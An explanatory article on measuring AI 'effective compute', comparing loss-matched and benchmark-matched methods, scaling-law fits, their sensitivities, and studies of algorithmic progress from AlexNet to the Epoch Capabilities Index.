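# Effective compute measured by loss and by task performance

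## What effective compute means and why it needs a yardstick

Effective compute measures how good an AI model is by the amount of training computation that an older, fixed method would have needed to produce an equally good one. If a new model took 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and a 2020 method would have needed 10²² to match it, the new model's effective compute is 10²², ten times the computation it actually used. Researchers use the measure to put better methods and more computation on a single scale, and some AI developers refer to it in their safety policies.

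In a post accompanying an early study of the subject, OpenAI compared measuring effective compute to adjusting prices for inflation, because a given amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. An inflation rate depends on which goods statisticians choose to price, and effective compute similarly depends on what counts as "equally good". For example, two language models can predict text equally well but get very different scores on exam questions.

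### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. It does so by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, its parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that this takes, and a simple rule estimates it:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

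The factor of six comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four more, for a total of about six. The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, but this is usually a small share of the total. The rule closely matches a European Commission example reported in PPC Land's *eu clarifies ai model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens come to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

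Pretraining loss is the average error of a model's predictions on text held back from training. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss is the average over many tokens, measured in nats. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%. A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of questions or problems with a scoring rule, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of correct answers.

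A scaling law is a curve of performance against compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, the network design behind most current language models, and found that loss falls as a power of compute. With the budget spent optimally the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Later work usually adds a floor, as Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, do:

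L(C) = E + A × (C/C₀)^(−γ)

Here E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. C₀ is an arbitrary starting budget, and A and γ are fitted to training runs.

### Reading a model off the reference curve

With such a curve in hand, the definition of effective compute takes four steps.

1. Fix a reference recipe: one architecture, one kind of data and one training method, which may grow in size but not otherwise change.
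2. Fix a yardstick Y, the measure on which two models count as equal. It might be loss on a given corpus or accuracy on a given benchmark.
3. Train the reference recipe at several budgets, measure each result on Y, and draw the curve f_Y(C) through the points.
4. Measure the new model on Y and find the compute at which the reference curve has the same value.

In symbols, for a new model that really used compute C:

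C_eff = f_Y⁻¹(Y(model))

compute multiplier = C_eff / C

When the yardstick is loss and the curve has the form above, inverting the curve gives C_eff = C₀ × (A/(L − E))^(1/γ). Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, which has no floor, a 1% lower loss corresponds to 22% more compute, and a 10% lower loss to about eight times as much. A small error in the measured loss therefore causes a large error in effective compute.

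The multiplier is also called compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated it without drawing a whole curve. They looked for benchmark results in which a smaller model with some improvement beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain.

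Step 4 is harder when the new model has a lower loss than any run of the reference recipe. This happened at the largest scale in *LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on how transformers encode the positions of words. *LeRoPE* extended the last straight segment of the baseline curve. Real loss curves flatten as compute grows, so a straight extension reaches the new model's loss at too little compute, and the multiplier is, if anything, too low. Fitting a formula instead gave less stable results. Any loss floor between 0.3 and 1.0 nats fitted the baseline runs to within 0.006 nats, but the implied multipliers varied by as much as 0.14. Some fell below 1, which is impossible for a model that had the lower loss at every scale.

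Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on which compute is counted. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, using about 3% of BERT's training budget. Usually only the small model's training is counted, and leaving out the teacher's compute makes training appear more efficient.

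### Recipe, scale and yardstick

The formula does not specify the reference recipe, the scale of the comparison, or the yardstick. A different choice for any of these can change the effective compute calculated for the same model.

The effect of the baseline recipe is the easiest to see. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) introduces an architecture called NESTOR and compares its loss with that of two baselines: a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, and a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. At the largest scale tested, the dense recipe would have needed an estimated 4.1 times NESTOR's compute to reach the same loss, and the MoE recipe 1.22 times. Both figures are correct measures of NESTOR's efficiency gain, but neither means much without the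 name of the baseline.

The choice of reference recipe also affects measured rates of progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, consider a series of MoE transformers that differ only in their steadily growing compute budgets. The series appears to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, an older kind of network, but nothing when measured against dense transformers, because the multiplier over them stays at about 2. These figures are extrapolated from small experiments and published estimates, but the logic does not depend on their exact values. The apparent progress against LSTMs occurs without any new invention between one model and the next.

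That example already involves scale. On a graph with compute on a logarithmic axis, the multiplier is the horizontal distance between the reference curve and the new recipe's curve. The distance is the same at every height only if one curve is a sideways copy of the other. Suppose that both recipes have the same floor and that their losses above it are a × C^(−α) for the reference and b × C^(−β) for the new recipe. Setting the two equal and solving gives

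multiplier = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

where C is the compute that the new model used. If the exponents are equal, C drops out and one number describes the improvement everywhere; Chu and colleagues prove a version of this for laws with separate terms for parameters and data. If the new exponent is 10% larger, each tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by a further 26%.

Epoch AI gives the usual formula for effective compute as efficiency gain times training compute, and warns that it assumes parallel scaling curves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the efficiency term to the economist's residual, the growth in output that growth in inputs does not explain. Real curves are only sometimes parallel. NESTOR and its MoE baseline had scaling exponents that matched to three digits, and the multiplier between them showed no trend over four scales. Chen and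 colleagues, however, report a design with a 1.8-fold advantage at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which they project will grow to 2.7-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether the slope of scores against compute on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, changed between periods, and found no statistically significant change. But all the estimated changes were positive, and the basic slope was measured imprecisely (0.64, with a standard error of 0.25), so the test could easily have missed a moderate steepening.

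*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on the use of compute in AI regulation, notes that any definition of effective compute has to choose a performance metric, and that the result tracks risk only as well as that metric does. How much the choice of metric changes the result is harder to isolate, because published comparisons often change the metric and the recipe together. For example, Chen and colleagues' largest model has the 1.8-fold advantage given above when measured by loss against a standard transformer that they trained themselves. On CORE, a composite of benchmark tasks, the same model matches the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with roughly 20 times less compute. Some of the gap between these two figures may come from the move from loss to tasks, and some surely comes from comparing a 2026 model with one from 2020, but the figures alone cannot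 separate the causes. Separating them would require measuring the same model against the same reference recipe on both metrics.

### The origin of the idea: AlexNet and ImageNet

The term "effective compute" entered the study of AI progress through Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their results concern image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and are no guide to the pace of progress in current language models, but the method and most of its difficulties already appear in the paper.

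Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern interest in neural networks, as their yardstick. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their copy of AlexNet included the right label in its top five predictions 79.1% of the time. They then trained later networks, mostly from public code, and recorded how much compute each had used when it first reached that accuracy. The most efficient, EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It took 4 passes through the data instead of 90, about 22 times fewer, and each pass used about half as much compute. Over the seven years, the compute required halved about every 16 months. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

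The number is sensitive to details of training and measurement. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculated that the gain would have been 30-fold if its training had stopped there. Smoothing the newer networks' learning-rate schedule often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with little effect on their final accuracy. The rate also varied by benchmark. On English-to-French translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years. Epoch AI later estimated that choosing an easy or a hard score threshold could by itself change the apparent pace about tenfold.

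Hernandez and Brown also measured something different from what they defined as effective compute. They defined it as the compute that would have been needed to match the systems of 2018 by scaling up the models of 2012, with more parameters and data but no new ideas. Their 44-fold figure is instead the reduction in compute that newer networks need to reach the old model's performance. The two measures agree if the curves are parallel, but may differ otherwise.

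Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used by the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, and thought 25 was probably too low for the leading systems. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) credits them, among others, with the concept and applies it to text. It replaces parameters and training data with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the calendar year.

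### Model M

A hypothetical language model, M, trained with 10²² FLOP, lets us compare yardsticks while keeping the model fixed. By the rule of six, that is enough compute to train a model with 9 billion parameters on about 185 billion tokens. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, EU guidelines generally treat a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP, which is ten times M's.

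M's training compute is fixed at 10²² FLOP, but its effective compute is defined only relative to a reference recipe and a yardstick. Once the recipe is fixed, we can use each task's reference curve to convert M's score on that task into a compute figure, called M's implied compute on the task. M has one such figure per task, and the figures can differ.

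## Matching models by pretraining loss

When the yardstick is pretraining loss, the reference curve is the scaling law given earlier, fitted to the reference recipe's training runs. Its inverse turns a loss L into effective compute:

C_eff = C₀ × (A / (L − E))^(1/γ)

Fitting the curve of loss against compute takes most of the work. The same amount of compute can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer, and only the split with the lowest loss belongs on the curve. Researchers therefore train models of many sizes and keep the lower edge of all their training curves, called the compute-optimal frontier. Gundlach and colleagues trained each model in their scaling experiments on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation. Training a model for too long doesn't change the frontier, but a run that stops early may never reach it. Tuning the reference models matters as much,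 because a poor learning rate raises their losses and makes the new model's multiplier too large.

Take model M, trained with 10²² FLOP, and suppose that the reference recipe follows

L(C) = 1.70 + 0.50 × (C / 10²²)^(−0.15)

At M's budget, the reference recipe reaches a loss of 2.20, which is 0.50 above the floor of 1.70. M reaches 2.15, which is 0.45 above the floor. Dividing 0.50 by 0.45 gives 1.11, and raising that to the power 1/0.15 gives 2.02. M's effective compute is therefore about 2.0 × 10²² FLOP, and its compute multiplier is 2.0. Doubling the reference recipe's budget would lower its loss by the same 0.05 nats, or about 2%.

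### The irreducible loss

The loss has a floor, E, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a cup of", even a perfect predictor has to divide its probability between tea and coffee. E depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so it should be the same for every model tested on the same tokenized text.

Researchers can't observe E directly, so they infer it from how the curve flattens, and their estimates differ. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.9 nats for C4, a corpus of web pages, for which an earlier study found 1.87. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 Chinchilla study found 1.69 on a different corpus, but a reanalysis of that study's data gave 1.8.

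A disagreement of 0.1 nats hardly matters near the runs that produced the fit, but it matters a great deal further out. The table compares three possible reference curves for model M. They have the same loss and slope at 10²² FLOP, so they would be hard to distinguish using runs around that budget, but they have different floors. Each entry is the compute multiplier of a new model that used 10²² FLOP and reached the loss on the left.

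| Loss of the new model | E = 1.60 | E = 1.70 | E = 1.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.95 | 75 | 102 | 187 |
| 1.85 | 1,100 | 3,100 | 66,000 |

The formula divides by L − E, which shrinks as the new model improves, so a fixed error in E or in the measured loss has a larger effect on the estimate. With E at 1.70, measuring the loss 0.01 nats too low inflates effective compute by 16% at a loss of 2.15 and by 58% at 1.85.

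Comparisons between two fitted curves are less sensitive to the floor, E. If both recipes have the same floor, E cancels when the two losses are set equal, so it affects the multiplier only through the exponents fitted to each curve. Gundlach and colleagues refitted their data with floors from 1.6 to 2.2 and found that the exponents changed relatively little.

### Why researchers favour loss

Loss is a low-noise measurement because it averages graded scores over many tokens of held-out text. Gundlach and colleagues' test set, for example, has half a million tokens. By comparison, a benchmark of 500 questions marked right or wrong has a sampling error of about two percentage points for a model that gets half of them right. The low noise of loss shows in Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, which explain at least 98% of its variation, with a statistical error of at most 0.001 on each exponent.

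Loss also measures progress in models too small to do anything useful. Gundlach and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a loss of 10.8 nats. A transformer with 3.6 million parameters reached 5.3, although a model of that size would probably do no better than chance on an exam. Small models also take little compute to train. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a data-centre chip already several generations old.

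A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun works on the same principle. Entrants train a model of roughly 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a corpus of web text, and the fastest run on eight H100 chips holds the record. Because the target loss and the data stay fixed, the records form a series of loss-matched comparisons. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), a post by a member of Gundlach's team, found that nearly all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations, and that other software improvements contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The split is approximate because AI models estimated the operation counts, but it suggests that FLOP counts capture nearly all of this contest's progress.

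### Tokenizers, corpora and missing losses

A loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model that uses them has a higher loss per token even if it predicts the text equally well. The usual remedy is to spread the loss over the bytes of the original text, which no tokenizer can change:

bits per byte = (loss in nats × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

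If M's tokenizer averages four bytes per token, its loss of 2.15 nats per token equals 0.78 bits per byte. Another model with a loss of 2.60 nats per token and an average of five bytes per token has a loss of 0.75 bits per byte, so it predicts better despite its higher loss per token. Converting a whole reference curve to bits per byte multiplies A and E by the same constant and leaves the implied compute unchanged.

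The choice of held-out text has no such remedy. A model trained largely on encyclopedias will look more efficient on encyclopedia text than on computer code, and for mixture-of-experts models the multiplier can change between text that resembles the training data and text that does not. Gundlach and colleagues avoid the problem by training and testing everything on C4 with one tokenizer, but this means they cannot measure progress in data or tokenizers. For data, they take a factor of about 3 from a study that ranked datasets by the evaluation scores of models trained on them, so their 75.8-fold total for small models is only partly based on matching loss.

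The corpus and tokenizer may also affect the exponent, and therefore how much compute a given drop in loss represents. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer, close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that another study found with the same tokenizer and slightly different data. The Chinchilla study, which used a different tokenizer and different data, found 0.154. Cutting the reducible part of the loss by 10% is equivalent to using about twice the compute if the exponent is 0.154, and about three times the compute if it is 0.093.

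For some models, only the developer knows the loss. If a model's weights are public, anyone can compute its loss by running the chosen text through it, but outsiders cannot do this if the developer offers only a chat service that returns no token probabilities. Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models by log perplexity, another name for loss, but such a collection can include only models for which someone has reported the figure.

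Fine-tuning can also make loss misleading. Training a model to answer questions politely changes its next-word predictions, so it may predict raw web pages worse than before. The higher loss would imply that the model had lost effective compute, even though it had become more useful. It is therefore better to measure the base model, before any fine-tuning. That figure describes only pretraining, and it is unavailable when a developer releases only the tuned version.

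### LSTMs, transformers and the effect of scale

Kaplan and colleagues had already found in 2020 that the loss curves of LSTMs and transformers are not parallel. When they plotted loss against the number of parameters, the transformers' advantage grew with model size. Much of the difference came from the use of context. LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did, but their predictions stopped improving after roughly the first hundred tokens, while those of transformers kept improving.

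Gundlach and colleagues turned this into a measurement of compute. They trained one-layer LSTMs, a design that would have been available in 2012, and modern transformers at sizes from about 1.6 million to between 20 and 30 million parameters. For each architecture, they tested eight learning rates at each of eleven widths and fitted a rule for how the best rate changes with size. They then fitted a power law to each architecture's frontier, which gave an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. By the earlier formula for non-parallel curves, this gap raises the multiplier about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

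Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports these figures from the November 2025 version of the paper. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the curves to 10²³ FLOP and including other improvements of the period gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold.

One of those other improvements also depends on scale. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models. The Chinchilla study showed that the training data should grow about as fast as the model, and that the older advice becomes less efficient as the compute budget grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the efficiency gain from switching to the newer advice using published formulas instead of measuring it. Their estimate was 3.7-fold for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

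Everything else the team tested contributed little. They took a 3.6-million-parameter transformer and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. AdamW, the standard method for updating parameters, was worth a factor of 1.67 over plain gradient descent, and a newer activation function was worth 1.17. Reverting four changes at once showed a combined gain of 1.33-fold, well below the 3.55-fold expected from multiplying their separate factors. The combined gain was 2.7-fold when read from individual training curves instead of the fitted scaling curves, so even at this size the result depends heavily on how one reads a loss curve. In its summary of the 2025 results, MIT FutureTech, the team's research group, said that the scale-independent changes they tested add up to less than tenfold and under 10% of the total improvement at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, while the move to transformers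 and the Chinchilla correction account for 91%.

Epoch AI objects that the large estimates rely on a long extrapolation. The experiments ran between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the result at 10²³ lies five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The strength of the scale dependence might change over that range. The LSTM curve has to be extrapolated even further. To find the LSTM that would match a transformer trained with 10²³ FLOP, the curve must extend to 10²³ FLOP times the multiplier being estimated.

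Gundlach and colleagues' own checks support the objection. In a later revision of the paper, they varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curve matched to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Their central estimate for 2012 to 2023 also changed, from 6,930-fold in the version presented at ICML 2026 to 3,360-fold in the later revision. The share due to scale-dependent changes is steadier, at about 88%, but it is a share of the logarithm of the gain. On that scale, the 2.6-fold gain from the remaining changes makes up 12% of the 3,360-fold total.

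Better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the exponent gap, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which leaves little room for the advantage on long contexts that Kaplan and colleagues had found for transformers, so longer passages might widen the gap. There is good evidence that the multiplier grew with compute over the measured range, but the estimate of its size at 10²³ FLOP is close to a guess.

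### Other small-scale measurements

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) addressed the same question in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* by sorting innovations into two classes. Compute-independent innovations help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help little, or even do harm, until models are large. The team tested some of these innovations on small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, co-author Josephson (2025) reports that the model had about 165 million parameters and that the team matched runs by loss on OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages.

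Layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, all compute-independent changes, together gave a multiplier of about 3.5. FlashAttention speeds up training by moving less data around the chip, and Gundlach and colleagues cite it as an advance that leaves the FLOP count unchanged. It should therefore add almost nothing to a multiplier counted in operations, so most of the gain presumably came from the other two changes. The methods that Sanderson and colleagues classed as compute-dependent made the smaller models worse but caught up with the baseline as size increased. This fits the classification, but the methods had not yet produced a gain, and two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

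They took their figure for the transformer, a gain of 20 to 50 times, from the 2017 paper that introduced the design. That paper compared the training compute of systems with similar translation quality, so the figure is task-matched. For example, the base transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, against 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for the best earlier English-to-German system. Josephson compares this figure with a loss-matched 3.5 to argue that the largest advances depend on compute, but the two figures differ in how they were measured as well as in the innovation they describe.

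Estimates of the gain from a single innovation can vary even when they use the same measure. For rotary position encoding, Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 44%. They cite 70% from Sanderson and colleagues, and 10 to 30% from the group that first tested the method widely. They expect the benefit to depend on passage length, which differs between studies.

### The debate over scale dependence in 2026

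If the largest gains grow with compute, a single invention can look like years of steady progress, as in the earlier example of transformers compared with LSTMs. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), argues that this effect accounts for most of the rapid progress that Ho and colleagues estimated. He concludes that, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have probably contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018. He wrote the post quickly and says he is not an expert, and his argument relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues' measurements.

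Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) quantifies the difference using the paper's 2025 figures. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the path that training budgets took, but would have risen 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought suspects that the true difference is larger, because the paper assigns mixture-of-experts models a constant twofold gain, while later studies estimate gains that grow with compute. Those studies disagree widely, with one finding a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

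Not every multiplier grows with scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that the speedrun's improvements carried over from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters with slightly smaller gains. The contest's founder has said that some of them are unlikely to scale. Some may help at only one model size. A loss-matched test at small scale can therefore miss a method that needs a lot of compute or overrate one that works only on small models.

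Forethought draws two conclusions about a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research on algorithms. The proposal is based on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If most past algorithmic gains needed growing compute budgets, a cap would slow progress more than that assumption implies, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. If budgets keep growing, the research would be hard to suppress, because even a crude version of a strongly scale-dependent method would stand out in a large experiment. Nearly all the measurements behind these conclusions about capability are of loss. Forethought thinks important post-training methods probably also gain from scale, but knows of no study that plots their compute multiplier against training compute.

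## Matching models by benchmark performance

A task-matched figure takes the same four steps as a loss-matched one, with a benchmark score in place of the loss. The score may come from one benchmark or an average over several. Researchers can also estimate a capability index from many benchmarks and relate that index to compute.

### A curve of accuracy against compute

Accuracy tends to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted this S-shape with a law that has only two constants:

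−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy as a share of 1, C is training compute, and A and α take different values on each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, where guessing already earns marks, the team first rescaled the score so that chance counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

Q′ = (Q − Q_chance) / (1 − Q_chance)

Inverting the law gives a model's effective compute from its score: C_eff = (A / (−ln Q))^(1/α).

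The Apple team ran 130 experiments with one transformer design, trained on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. The largest models had 17 billion parameters and were trained on about 350 billion tokens. To test the law, the team fitted it to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, all with 20 tokens per parameter, then predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. Over 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, or 4.7% of the score. The error was half a point on SciQ, which tests science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics problems.

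A two-point error in a benchmark score can cause a proportionally larger error in the compute multiplier. Suppose that on some benchmark α is 0.2 and the reference recipe is estimated to score 60% at model M's budget of 10²² FLOP. If M scores 66%, its multiplier is (ln 0.60 / ln 0.66)⁵, or 2.8. If the reference recipe would actually have scored 62%, the multiplier falls to 2.0, the same as M's loss-matched multiplier.

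The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Krajewski and colleagues compared their law with a more flexible one with six constants. The simpler law had a lower average error, but each law was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks. They also tried predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Two versions of this two-step method had average relative errors of 6.4% and 6.7%, compared with 2.0% for predicting accuracy directly from compute, though these averages appear to cover only five multiple-choice benchmarks.

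Small models are of little use for these fits. The team left out runs that scored less than five points above chance because their scores were too noisy. On a hard benchmark, this can exclude most of the low-compute experiments that loss-matching relies on.

### The threshold problem

The simplest task-matched comparison picks one score on one benchmark and asks how much compute each recipe needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this with AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. The answer depends on the score they picked, as an invented example shows. Let two recipes have these accuracy curves:

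reference: 0.80 − 0.40 × (C / 10²²)^(−0.2)

new: 0.90 − 0.40 × (C / 10²²)^(−0.2)

At every budget the new recipe scores exactly ten points higher. The compute multiplier between them nevertheless runs from 2.5 to infinity.

| Score to reach | Reference recipe (FLOP) | New recipe (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 2.5 |
| 50% | 4.2 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²² | 4.2 |
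| 70% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²³ | 32 |
| 75% | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 243 |
| 80% | never | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | infinite |

Epoch AI objected that the importance Hernandez and Brown's method assigns to software depends on the performance threshold chosen. If the threshold is easy, the old training recipe could have reached it with modestly more compute, so better software looks unimportant. Software appears to explain nearly everything when the threshold is hard, because the old recipe would need an enormous amount of compute to reach it or could not reach it at all.

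Matching at the old model's score, as Hernandez and Brown did, always gives a finite multiplier because the old recipe produced that score. Matching at the new model's score may not, because the old recipe may never reach it. Even when both multipliers are finite, they can differ. In the example, the old recipe scores 40% at 10²² FLOP and the new one scores 50%. Matching at 40% gives a multiplier of 3.1, and matching at 50% gives 4.2.

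Recipes that never reach a threshold also occur in practice. When Krajewski and colleagues trained the same models on C4's web pages instead of their mixture, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance for every budget up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. On eight other tasks, the C4 models rose more than ten points above chance. With C4 as the reference data, the mixture's multiplier could therefore be measured on those eight tasks but not on a coding test, at least within that range.

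It is hard to tell from runs of this size whether "never" is literally true. When the team estimated the highest attainable score on WebQS, a set of factual questions, by fitting it to the data, they got 51%, but they considered this estimate unlikely to be correct.

### Averages and their weights

Averaging several benchmarks makes the figure less dependent on the quirks of any one test. It also introduces weights, and these can change the multiplier a great deal. Suppose that M and the reference recipe take two tests, and that near M's budget the reference scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

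| Test | Reference score at 10²² FLOP | Gain per tenfold compute | M's score | M's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 50% | 20 points | 54% | 1.6 |
| Reasoning | 30% | 10 points | 45% | 32 |

When the tests are weighted equally, M averages 49.5%, while the reference recipe averages 40% and gains 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute. M's 9.5-point lead corresponds to a multiplier of 10^(9.5/15), or 4.3. The multiplier is 2.2 if the knowledge test has 80% of the weight and 12 if the reasoning test does.

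Even with equal weights, some tests affect the combined multiplier more than others. In this straight-line case, the logarithm of the combined multiplier is an average of the logarithms for the separate tests, with each test counted in proportion to its weight times its slope. The knowledge test counts twice as much as the reasoning test here because its scores respond twice as strongly to compute. Changing the units of a test's scores also changes the combined multiplier. If the knowledge test has four options per question, correcting its scores for guessing stretches the scale by a third, and the equal-weight multiplier drops from 4.3 to 3.6.

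An average score may be easier to predict than individual benchmark scores. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law to the mean of ten chance-corrected scores and predicted that mean for the larger runs with a relative error of 2.1%. When they predicted the ten benchmarks separately, the errors averaged 3.3%. The ten exclude GSM8K and LBPP, a coding test, the two benchmarks that were hardest to predict. The team had no theoretical reason to expect the law to hold for an average, and called this work a pilot study.

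### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Both methods require every model to take the same tests. This is rarely possible over several years, because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies their method to continuously updated data and adjusts the scale to make it easier to read.

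The method represents the score of model m on benchmark j as a logistic function:

score(m, j) = σ(s_j × (θ_m − d_j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ_m is the model's capability, d_j is the benchmark's difficulty, and s_j is a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steeper when the questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

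The data consisted of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Shared benchmarks make up for the missing scores. If one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one, the medium test connects both models and all three tests. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Since only differences matter, the team set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. On a benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 3, the formula would give them scores of 23% and 88%.

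Nothing so far involves compute. That comes in with a second equation:

θ_m = k × ln(C_m) + b_m

C_m is the model's training compute, k is the capability gained per unit of log compute, and b_m stands for the quality of its algorithms and data. Give the reference recipe the value b_ref, and the multiplier follows:

compute multiplier = exp((b_m − b_ref) / k)

Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a small change in it has a large effect on the estimate of effective compute. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. They assumed that models within a generation shared the same recipe and differed only in compute. The estimates were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168. At the average, the gap of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to 520 times more effective compute. At 0.20 it corresponds to 190 times more, and at 0.12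 to 6,300 times more. They were suspicious of the lowest value, from LLaMA 3.1, but had no strong reason to exclude it.

They also estimated k from all models with known or estimated compute, which gave 0.22 and would shrink the same gap to about 120 times. The 0.22 is probably too high, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope of a line fitted to all of them includes some of the effect of better methods.

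The second equation also assumes that k is the same for every recipe, which makes the lines of capability against log compute parallel. The loss curves of LSTMs and transformers are not parallel. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that k might change as methods improve, but they lacked frontier models at sufficiently different scales to test whether it does.

The first equation assumes that one number describes a model's capability. The team chose this assumption for simplicity and says it is false. Claude models, for example, did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A specialised model's effective compute therefore depends on how many benchmarks in the collection test its strengths, although the index may still predict most scores well.

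The index also has weights, although nobody sets them by hand. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit would count each half as a full benchmark, doubling the influence of the same questions. The collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

### Controlled and observational comparisons

In a controlled comparison, one laboratory trains models with both recipes and changes only what it wants to study. The switch from a data mixture to C4 was controlled because the architecture, training setup and tests stayed the same. An observational comparison uses models that developers have already released, which differ in recipe, data and developer at once. The capability index is observational, except for the attempt to estimate k within families.

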